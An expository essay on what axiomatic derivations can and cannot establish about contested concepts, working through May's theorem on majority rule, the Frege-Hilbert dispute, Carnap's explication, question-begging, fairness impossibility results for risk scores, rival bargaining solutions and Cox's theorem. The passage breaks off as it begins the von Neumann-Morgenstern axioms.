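# Axioms for Contested Concepts: When Formal Derivations Clarify and When They Mislead

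## What an axiomatic derivation proves

An axiomatic derivation begins with a few premises, called axioms, in exact and usually mathematical form, and proves what follows from them. It does not prove the axioms themselves. Euclid organised geometry in this way. In the twentieth century, economists and philosophers applied the method to ideas that people disagree about, such as what makes a choice rational or a collective decision fair. Researchers have since extended it to consciousness and to corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its overseers.

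In each of these fields, someone has proved a theorem and someone else has rejected what it seems to settle. The mathematics is seldom wrong. To find the source of the disagreement, it helps to know what sort of concept is in dispute and then to follow one short proof from beginning to end.

### Contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disagreements about a painting. People who argue over whether it is in oils or tempera agree on how to use those words, so examining the paint can settle the matter, but people who argue over whether it is a work of art may not share a use of the term. Gallie held that some disputes of the second kind are genuine even though no argument can end them, and gave seven conditions for a concept to produce them. The first five are that the concept expresses approval of an achievement, that the achievement has several parts,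 that people can rank the importance of those parts differently without contradicting themselves, that nobody can predict how the achievement will have to change with circumstances, and that each party knows others use the term differently and defends its own use against theirs. The last two are that all the parties accept the authority of an original exemplar, and that their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. These two distinguish a contested concept from a muddled one, where people argue only because one word covers two different ideas.

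Democracy was one of Gallie's examples. Some people take it to mean chiefly that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that citizens have equal access to political office, and others that citizens participate continuously at every level. A theorem about majority voting may be correctly proved and still not persuade someone who understands democracy as participation.

Gallie suspected that no purely naturalistic concept, one that carries no appraisal, would meet his conditions for being essentially contested. Consciousness may be such a concept, since people who disagree about which systems are conscious may simply be disagreeing about a fact. But it is contested at least in the looser sense that competent users apply the concept differently.

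### The parts of a derivation

Before anyone can prove anything about voting, someone has to translate an informal statement ("every voter should count the same") into a formal condition ("exchanging two voters' ballots never changes the result"). The proof cannot show whether this translation step is correct, because the proof starts from the formal condition. Often the informal statement describes a desideratum, a property that people want a rule or system to have, which acts as an axiom once it is stated formally.

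A proof also relies on structural assumptions, which specify what options exist, what counts as an input, and which combinations of inputs can occur. Authors often build these assumptions into the notation instead of listing them as axioms, so a reader who checks only the listed axioms can miss them.

The results come in three main kinds. A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when a certain formula describes them. For example, suppose an agent chooses among finitely many options. The agent's preferences are complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, the agent ranks x at least as high as z) exactly when every option can be given a number such that the agent prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with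 equal numbers. A characterization theorem proves that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a set of axioms, so anyone who rejects the rule has to give up an axiom. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule satisfies all the axioms in a set, so everyone has to give up at least one. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective rankings is the best-known impossibility theorem.

An axiom is logically independent of the others if they can all hold while it fails. Logical independence is unrelated to two conditions with similar names, the independence axiom of expected utility theory and Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

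### A small success: May's theorem

Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) proves one of the cleanest characterization theorems, for a group deciding between two alternatives, x and y. A voter's ballot is 1 if they prefer x, −1 if they prefer y, and 0 if they are indifferent. A voting rule f takes the list of ballots and returns 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins, and 0 for a tie. Under majority rule, the alternative that more voters prefer wins, and equal numbers give a tie.

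May's theorem concerns rules that return exactly one result for every possible list of ballots, a property called decisiveness. May's own list of conditions includes it; many later statements treat it as part of what a voting rule is, which makes it a structural assumption. Among such rules, majority rule is the only one with these three properties:

- Anonymity: rearranging the ballots among the voters does not change the result.
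- Neutrality: if every voter switches x and y, the result switches too. In symbols, f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one voter then moves towards x while the others stay put, x wins.

*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a presentation that borrows May's title, sets out the proof in three steps. Majority rule clearly has all three properties, so the proof has to show that no other rule does. By anonymity, the result can depend only on how many ballots of each kind there are.

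Suppose first that x and y have equal support but x wins. If we switch x and y on every ballot, neutrality requires that y win. But the switch leaves the numbers of 1s, 0s and −1s unchanged, so x must still win, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out a win for y, so equal support gives a tie.

If x leads by one vote, changing one ballot for x to indifference makes support equal, so the result is a tie. Changing the ballot back makes x win, by positive responsiveness. A lead of two reduces to a lead of one in the same way, and so on for larger leads. If y leads instead, switching the alternatives on every ballot puts x in the lead, so x wins. By neutrality, y then wins on the original ballots, which completes the proof.

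Hansen also shows that the conditions are logically independent by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it but satisfies the others. For each rule, Hansen includes a reason someone might want it.

| Condition given up | Rule that keeps the rest | Why someone might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Majority rule, but a tie adopts both alternatives | The alternatives are compatible |
| Anonymity | Majority rule with one voter's ballot counting twice | A chair or an expert should weigh more |
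| Neutrality | x needs more than twice as many votes as y to win | x would amend a constitution |
| Positive responsiveness | An alternative wins only if everyone votes for it; all else is a tie | The group wants consensus before it acts |

The theorem can help people who vaguely distrust majority rule identify what they object to, without requiring them to accept majority rule. If they worry that a bare majority might rewrite the constitution, they object to neutrality and need not dispute that voters count equally.

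The doubter may also object to a structural assumption rather than to any of the listed conditions. Suppose the complaint is that a lukewarm majority can override a minority with a great deal at stake. Ballots in May's setting cannot express strength of feeling because each must be 1, 0 or −1, and this assumption excludes the complaint before any axiom is stated. The setting also excludes deciding by a lottery weighted by votes, since the possible results do not include lotteries.

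The formal condition is stronger than the undeniable-sounding claim it translates, that "the result should respond to voters." It requires that a single voter's change of mind break any tie. If it required only that a gain in support never hurt an alternative, the unanimity rule would also satisfy it, and the theorem would fail.

May thought the case of two alternatives was enough, since one can build up a group's pattern of choice from its decisions on each pair. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the group's preferences are transitive. If the group chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, the pairwise decisions do not determine what it should choose from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives many methods meet May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks, so the conditions pick out a single method only when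 there are two alternatives.

### Truths about a subject, or conditions that define one

Someone can accept May's proof and still ask whether its axioms of anonymity and neutrality state facts about fair voting or define what "fair" means. Gottlob Frege and David Hilbert argued over the same question about the axioms of geometry around 1900.

*The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the dispute to Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1899). Hilbert treated "point" and "line" as placeholders for any things that stand in the relations the axioms specify. In a letter to Frege, he suggested "love, law, chimney-sweep" as an example. On this view, a set of axioms defines a structure. The view also provides a way to prove that an axiom is logically independent of the others, meaning that it does not follow from them. Hilbert gave the words new meanings,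 for instance letting "point" stand for a pair of real numbers, under which the other axioms were true and that one was false. Hansen's four rules prove the independence of May's conditions in the same way.

Frege took axioms to be truths about a subject one already understands. Truths cannot contradict each other, so a set of genuine axioms needs no proof of consistency. On this view, someone who gives "point" a new meaning is talking about something else. Frege also denied that consistency guarantees existence. For example, "A is an intelligent being", "A is omnipresent" and "A is omnipotent" may be consistent with each other even if nothing satisfies all three. On one reading, Frege had a deeper worry too, that sentences can contradict each other because of what their words mean, even when their form shows no contradiction. The encyclopedia's example is the pair "Jones had a nightmare"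 and "Jones didn't have a dream", which is consistent if the nouns are treated as placeholders but contradictory because a nightmare is a dream.

Modern logic grew largely out of Hilbert's approach, which treats axioms as definitions. For contested concepts, an author can still present axioms as either truths or definitions, and the choice determines which objections apply. An author who presents axioms as truths about consciousness needs evidence that they are true. Axioms presented as a definition can't be wrong in that way, but the author still needs to give a reason to think they define what people were arguing about. Problems arise when an author avoids defending the truth of the axioms by calling them a definition, then presents the results as discoveries about consciousness.

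### Replacing a concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a method he called explication, which deliberately replaces an inexact concept with an exact one for particular purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists four criteria for a good replacement. It should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful in further theory, and simple. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and one can be traded for another. Biologists gave up some similarity for fruitfulness when they stopped counting whales as fish. "Temperature" meets all four criteria well as a replacement for "warmer". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers give exact rules for applying the word, and the concept figures in simple laws such as the ideal gas law. Carnap held that no replacement is the correct one,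 though some serve a purpose better than others.

Deriving an absurd conclusion from plausible premises can expose an ambiguity, as Carnap's work on confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, shows. In 1945, Carl Hempel found that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap pointed out that the word covers two concepts. Evidence E may make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H|E) exceeds some threshold, or it may make H more probable than it was, so that P(H|E) > P(H). Some of Hempel's principles concern high probability and others concern an increase in probability, so the absurd conclusion no longer follows once the two concepts are distinguished.

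P. F. Strawson argued that offering exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by an ordinary one changes the subject instead of solving the problem. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains the reasoning with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Warm and cold seem incompatible, and there seems no reason to say that just one of the two people is mistaken, so it looks as though the plate is neither. If we switch to "temperature", the puzzle cannot arise, since a thermometer will show whose impression was off. But the switch does not explain what went wrong in the original argument, or why it looked sound.

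Carnap answered Strawson with an analogy. Ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a precision slicing instrument, isn't dodging the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) objects that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's puzzled person does have a question about ordinary concepts. Maher's own reply is better. Trying to state a claim exactly often reveals that it was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, the result it gives is some evidence about the present case. One can also translate the exact proof back into ordinary words and check whether it is still convincing. Pinder accepts that such arguments can work, but notes that they use both concepts, whereas Strawson objected most sharply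 to dropping the ordinary one.

So a theorem about the exact concept can bear on the original question if someone argues, in ordinary words, that the exact concept agrees with the original one where it matters. For May's theorem, this argument is easy to make for anonymity and harder for positive responsiveness.

### What an equivalence can add

Many economists want to predict what people do, which gives them a more direct reason to doubt the value of axioms. A representation theorem shows only that the axioms are equivalent to the theory, so stating the theory as axioms cannot make it fit the data any better. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical data set. If the choices of 78% of the people in it are compatible with utility maximization, the choices of the same 78% are compatible with the equivalent axioms.

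They answer that axioms persuade people, and that this is a respectable use of them. "You should maximize a utility function" sounds bizarre as advice about anything that involves emotion, but completeness and transitivity sound harmless to most people. The theorem proves that anyone who accepts these two axioms has also accepted the advice, in the sense that their choices will look as if they were maximizing a utility function. Axioms also break a theory into pieces that experimenters can test separately, so when the theory fails, they know which piece to replace first.

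Persuasion matters most when there are no data yet. Between 1948 and 1951, leading economists argued over expected utility, the theory that an agent values a gamble by the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz tended to see it as just one of a broad class of preferences. According to the historian Ivan Moscati, whose account Gilboa and colleagues follow, they changed their minds because of arguments about the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, many of them made in letters from the statistician Leonard Savage. Among other things, Savage showed that the most disputed axiom followed from another principle that they found compelling. The economists were choosing a tool for a generation of research before anyone could see how well it would work.

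This is good evidence about how a discipline came to adopt a framework, but much weaker evidence that the framework was right. Maurice Allais published a critique almost at once, and the psychologist Amos Tversky later liked to claim that he could devise an experiment to refute any axiom anyone named. Gilboa and colleagues themselves allow that an axiomatization can work as a framing effect, in which the same rule appeals more in one wording than in another. Because the axioms and the formula are equivalent, someone who finds the formula unacceptable has as much logical right to reject an axiom as someone who accepts the axioms has to accept the formula.

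Prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1979, is a case where an axiom did more than make a theory appealing. The theory described choices between very simple gambles well, but economists needed a version for gambles with many outcomes, where experiments become noisy. The obvious extension replaces each probability with a decision weight, but it sometimes ranks a gamble above another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings, and a better chance of reaching some. Hardly anyone would defend that ranking, which the dominance axiom rules out. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version avoids it, so the axiom was a good argument for preferring that version when the data could not show which was better.

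Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, describe how writing out a model can help a theorist even if it persuades no one. A theorist convinced that A leads to X may discover that the inference also needs B, and that B is hard to believe.

### Recommending, describing, defining

An axiom can serve as a recommendation, a claim about behaviour, or part of a definition, and what counts against it depends on its role. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. As a normative axiom, it recommends that people order their preferences this way, and a good objection is a case in which a thoughtful person violates it, is shown the violation, and finds no reason to change. An experiment in which most people violate it is not an objection, since people may fall short of standards they accept. As a descriptive axiom, transitivity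 is a claim about what people do, so the same experiment would count against it. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s of "preference reversals" that conflict with the descriptive claim.

An axiom used as a definition helps give a word its meaning. "Utility", for example, means whatever quantity represents the choices of someone who satisfies the axioms. Dekel and Lipman regard this kind of work as close to the heart of decision theory. To model temptation, a theorist must first decide which pattern of choices counts as temptation.

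Gilboa and colleagues identify two ways such a definition can fail; one is that people may not satisfy the axioms. Amartya Sen imagined a guest who likes apples but does not want to seem greedy, and so always takes the second-largest in the bowl. No fixed ranking of apples fits the guest's choices, because removing the largest apple changes which of the others the guest takes. A theorist can make the guest's choices satisfy the axioms by counting the guest's reputation as part of each option, but this is of little use to a researcher whose data cover only the apples.

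Even when the axioms hold, the name given to the derived quantity may also be misleading. If a person's choices under uncertainty satisfy Savage's axioms, one can calculate the person's "degrees of belief" from those choices. In an example of Robert Aumann's, a man satisfies all the axioms, but winnings would be worth less to him if his wife had died. He therefore has little interest in bets that pay off if she dies, and the calculation understates how likely he thinks her death is.

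The three uses are easy to confuse. Arrow wrote in 1951 of "lumping the two classes of theory together", meaning theories of rational and of actual behaviour, and economists at the time often did. The word "utility" adds to the confusion. An economist might observe that people's choices are roughly transitive, call the number that represents those choices their utility, and conclude that a market which gives them more utility has made them better off. Even if the observation is correct and the definition harmless, the conclusion also needs a premise about what is good for people, since someone can choose the better-paid job every time without being happier.

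## When axioms add knowledge and when they assume the conclusion

The premises of a valid proof guarantee its conclusion, so in one sense the conclusion is there from the start. Objecting only to that means objecting to every valid proof. Yet people do learn from proofs. The economists whom Savage persuaded already accepted the principle he started from, but had not noticed that it led to the axiom they disputed. The charge that an axiom "smuggles in" a conclusion must therefore mean something narrower, which philosophers have studied as begging the question.

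### Two accounts of begging the question

The crudest way to beg the question is to repeat the conclusion in other words. A less obvious case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, is the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering people. Both sides agree that murder is wrong, but they disagree about whether an execution counts as murder. The inference is valid, so the encyclopedia classes the fault as epistemic, meaning that the argument gives no one a new reason to believe the conclusion.

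On one account, an argument begs the question if a premise is no more believable than the conclusion. But if "believable" means "probable", every valid argument from a single premise begs the question, since a premise can't be more probable than something it entails. The account works better as a claim about where the support comes from. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009) discusses a version due to John Biro, on which an argument begs the question if people can justifiably believe a premise only on the basis of the conclusion. An example is "I clearly and distinctly perceive that there is a God, so there is a God." If we know that we live either in God's world, where perception is reliable, or in a demon's, where it is not, then nobody can trust the perception without first having a reason to believe in God.

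On the other account, an argument begs the question if nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise. An open textbook from CAUL, a council of university librarians, gives the example of inferring that the sky is blue from the premise that the sky is blue and grass is green. The argument is valid and its premise is true, but it is useless for persuading anyone. But someone who has already seen a proof can always avoid its conclusion by starting to doubt a premise, so the test has to be whether the doubter would have granted the premises before seeing the proof.

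The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. In the example about God, a careless doubter might grant the premise, but that would not make it justified. Ritola also describes a loan applicant who offers Mrs. Smith as a credit reference. The bank manager doesn't know Mrs. Smith, so the applicant assures the manager that she can be trusted. Both claims are acceptable on their own, because the manager could check each one separately. But a manager who doubts the applicant has no reason to take the applicant's word for Mrs. Smith.

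Whether an argument is circular also depends on what the audience knows. "Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor" is no help to someone who knows nothing else about Jones, but it is a good argument from a clerk who has just read the municipal register. In *Petitio Principii*, Sgaravatti defines an argument as circular for people with certain evidence if, given that evidence, they would need a justified belief in the conclusion to have a justified belief in the premises. This definition suits axioms because one reader may have good independent grounds for an axiom that another reader has no reason to accept.

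May's theorem does well on all these counts. People who are undecided about majority rule can accept anonymity because they think no citizen should have more power than another, a reason that has nothing to do with majorities. If May had assumed that the alternative with more supporters never loses, they would have had no such reason to accept his assumption.

### How a conclusion gets in

Authors seldom list their conclusion as an axiom. More often each axiom looks innocent and the disputed claim gets in by one of four routes:

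- The axiom is plausible in a weak reading, but the proof uses a strong one. "Capital punishment is murder" is hard to deny if "murder" means deliberate killing, but the argument needs it to mean wrongful killing.
- The proof relies on a structural assumption that the author has not listed, like the one that stops May's voters from expressing how strongly they feel.
- The translation step drops part of the concept. The author then proves something about the part that is left and announces it as a result about the whole.
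- A uniqueness result hides rival axioms. "The only rule that satisfies these conditions" sounds like a verdict, but another rule may be the only one that satisfies a different and equally attractive list.

In all four cases, the doubter has agreed to something other than what the argument needs. Three well-known derivations, the first of them fairly successful, show how much this matters in practice.

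### Group fairness: one word, several demands

Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were about as accurate for black defendants as for white defendants, and the figures from both organisations were correct.

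Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program generally cannot satisfy both sides. Four quantities matter for each group. The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend, and the precision is the share of those rated high-risk who do. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Any three of them fix the fourth:

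false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and the program has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both. With 1,000 people in each group, the formula is just counting:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
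| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

So a person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B. The designers can close that gap only by letting the precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

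Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions on scores that represent probabilities. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. One balance condition requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for non-reoffenders.

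Let x be the average score for non-reoffenders and y the average score for reoffenders. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). With a base rate of 50%, this gives x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 20%, it gives 4x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program predicts perfectly. The same is true for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears.

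This result clarifies the concept by separating at least two demands within "treat both groups alike", which had looked like one: a rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and people who will behave the same way should face the same chance of a wrong rating. Someone can find both attractive without having taken a side on COMPAS, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic, so it does not beg the question against either party. The result was also partly a rediscovery. Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

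The theorem does not determine which demand to give up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the choice to the use. It suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where each false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a doctor who reads every patient's score against one threshold.

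It is also unclear how much the conflict matters in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and colleagues (2023) found that many models come close to equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates if people accept small differences between groups, even when base rates differ moderately. This is consistent with the earlier proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that scores which nearly satisfy their conditions must come near one of the two exceptions, because how near depends on how much difference is allowed.

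Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, quantified the tradeoff between imbalance and miscalibration across groups. If a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, the net imbalance and net miscalibration between groups, suitably weighted, add up to the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Changing a score without making it more accurate can therefore only redistribute the total or increase it, whereas better prediction reduces it. Violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total is not proof that nobody is worse off. They also found that the conflict can vanish when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, so it depends partly on the structural assumption of a yes-or-no outcome.

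The deeper dispute is about whether fairness requires these conditions at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then go at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with a chance of 0.75 and 8 with 0.125, and room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land in exactly those proportions, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the miss rates are 10% and 40%, and the precision is 75% and 60%. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds in the example, and he concludes that none of the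 others is necessary for fairness.

If Hedden is right, the impossibility theorem poses no dilemma, because fairness does not require all of the conflicting conditions. In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argue that the coin example does not cover most automated decision systems in use today. Hedden's logic is sound against a condition meant for all predictors, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. But it does not refute the narrower claim that the condition applies in courts, where group membership has a history and affects people's lives in a way that a room number does not. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also challenges calibration, arguing that we do not think a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should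 be different.

People have also drawn conclusions that the theorem doesn't support, such as that courts cannot treat people fairly. The theorem's conditions all relate predictions to outcomes, and the translation step left out what a judge does with a prediction. Chouldechova warns that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Smola and Smola's use of their own theorem has a similar problem, this time involving a weak and a strong claim. Many familiar fairness criteria compare the average of some function of people's data across two groups. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, then however many such comparisons come out equal, some other comparison will not. They conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness. The proof is correct, but the conclusion needs the strong claim that every comparison of this form is a fairness criterion,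 not just the weak claim that many fairness criteria have this form. People who believe in checklists would reject the strong claim, because it would make a difference in average shoe size unfair if shoe size were in the data.

### Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky: rival axioms for a bargain

Suppose Ann and Ben can share some benefit if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they do not. An agreement gives Ann a utility of x and Ben a utility of y. In 1950 John Nash proposed four axioms for choosing the agreement:

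- Efficiency: no available agreement would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the set of agreements looks the same from both sides, they get the same.
- Scale covariance: changing the units in which we measure one person's utility does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

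The last axiom is usually called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. Nash proved that the only solution satisfying all four axioms is the agreement that maximizes the product xy.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the last with monotonicity. Their axiom implies that if new agreements become available but the most that Ann and Ben could each get stays the same, neither ends up with less. Again only one solution satisfies all four axioms, and it gives Ann and Ben the same fraction of the most that each could have had.

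The two solutions agree in simple cases. In the table, x and y are never negative, and each row allows fewer agreements than the one above it.

| Agreements available | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x + y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| x + y ≤ 1 and x + 4y ≤ 2 | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |

The three shared axioms determine the top and bottom rows. The top set is symmetric, so Ann and Ben split it equally. The bottom set becomes symmetric if we double Ben's utility numbers, which makes (2/3, 1/3) an equal split in the new units.

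The shared axioms do not settle the middle row, so the result depends on which one axiom is added to them. Under contraction independence, the choice is (1/2, 1/2), because the cap on Ben's share removes some agreements from the top set but leaves that one available. Under monotonicity, the choice is (2/3, 1/3). The middle set contains everything in the bottom set, and the most each person could get is the same in both, 1 for Ann and 1/2 for Ben. Monotonicity therefore guarantees Ann at least 2/3 and Ben at least 1/3, which together use up the whole amount.

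Each solution gives a result that looks odd by the other's standard. Under Nash's solution, Ann loses a sixth of a unit when the bottom set is replaced by the middle one, even though she could now have at least as much as before for any amount Ben receives. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* recounts that Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this kind of loss. Under their solution, however, Ben loses a sixth of a unit when the cap removes only agreements that nobody was going to choose.

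Which axiom is better depends on whether the most a person could have gained gives that person any claim. At (1/2, 1/2), Ben gets everything the cap allows him, while Ann gets half of the most she could have had. An arbitrator might find that unfair, but someone who thinks unchosen agreements are irrelevant will not. Neither uniqueness proof settles this disagreement, and quoting only one would hide the choice between the axioms.

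Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* isolates the disagreement even more neatly. It starts by requiring only that each person get at least the smaller of the amounts the two solutions would give them. Adding contraction independence to this requirement yields Nash's solution, and adding monotonicity yields Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nakamura's *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (2025) weakens contraction independence and obtains a family of solutions that lie between the two.

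Both sides also translate each agreement into only the utilities it produces, so it makes no difference whether Ann did all the work that created the benefit. Someone who thinks it should make a difference can accept both proofs as valid but will not accept either answer as fair.

### Cox's theorem: an assumption missing from the list

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common-sense requirements on belief. Let Bel(V | U) be a number for how strongly someone believes V on the supposition that U is true. Cox's first requirement is that the belief in not-V given U depends only on the belief in V given U. The second is that there is a function F such that

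Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

Probabilities meet both requirements, and for them F is multiplication. Cox's theorem, as people usually state it, is the converse, that any degrees of belief that meet the requirements are probabilities, perhaps measured on a different scale. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called this the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory.

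Notation that gives every belief a number already assumes that any two beliefs are comparable in strength, much as completeness assumes that any two options are comparable. Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that even someone who accepts this needs a further assumption.

The problem is in the step showing that F is associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Suppose a person believes four claims to various degrees, each claim implying the one before. The three beliefs that link them can be combined in two orders, and both must give the same answer. This shows that the equation holds for any x, y and z that occur together in such a chain, but the proof needs it to hold for all values. If there are only finitely many possibilities to have beliefs about, only finitely many combinations occur.

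Halpern built an example with twelve possibilities in four groups of three. The beliefs come from weights, as ordinary probabilities would, with one exception. When a supposition leaves all three members of the last group possible, Halpern moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first member to the second.

| Weights in the group | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
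|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern also multiplies each group's weights by a different power of ten, which cancels out of these fractions.) By Cox's second requirement, applying F to the first two fractions in a row must give the third. Suppose we combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. If we start with the last two, we get 5/19 from the second row and then (3 − δ)/19 from the fourth. If we start with the first two, we get 3/11 from the first row and then 3/19 from the third. The results differ, so F is not associative. Multiplication is associative and remains so under any change of scale, so these beliefs are not probabilities on any scale.

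These beliefs satisfy both of Cox's requirements with a smooth, increasing F. On any single supposition, they add up as probabilities do. Their only fault is in how beliefs on different suppositions relate to each other.

Halpern corrected one point in a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. Cox had noticed the gap and assumed, partway through the 1946 paper, that the associativity equation holds for all values. Most later accounts left this out. Halpern thinks this assumption makes Cox's position worse, because a smooth associative F is already multiplication on some scale. Readers who grant the assumption have therefore granted much of the conclusion. The only apparent reason to require associativity for values that never occur is that it holds for those that do, and a doubter need not find that convincing. Cox also needed similar equations for the function that turns a belief in V into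 a belief in not-V, and one of them is much harder to motivate.

In another repair, Jeff Paris proved the theorem rigorously by assuming that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, we can find a chain of claims whose degrees of belief are as close to those numbers as we like. This assumption requires infinitely many possibilities. One can supply them by adding an endless series of imagined coin tosses to the original problem, but then people must have orderly beliefs about coins they never cared about. Alternatively, one can require a single F to work for every problem a person might face. Each problem can then be finite, as long as there are infinitely many of them. An earlier proof by János Aczél assumed that belief takes every value in some range, which could mean that each value occurs somewhere or, more strongly, that each occurs on every supposition. Halpern could not tell which Aczél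 intended, and neither reading obviously suffices.

Halpern did not think any of this was a reason to abandon probability, which has other justifications. The version with a single F for all problems seems the most natural, and it is a fairly good argument for people who already think that one continuous scale of confidence should apply everywhere. But Halpern knew of no version that allows only finitely many degrees of belief. Someone who thinks that people can only be certain, confident, doubtful or a few things in between can accept all of these proofs without changing their mind.

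## What the expected utility axioms establish about an agent

Cox assumed that beliefs come as numbers. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed only that an agent has preferences, and derived numbers from those. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto had argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. We can score the drinks 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit the choices just as well. Expected utility weights such scores by probability, so arbitrary scores would make its recommendations arbitrary.

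### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Choices between gambles reveal more than choices between drinks. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and a lottery gives each of them some probability. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may be outcomes or further lotteries. The theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same as before, except that the options are now lotteries. The other two are:

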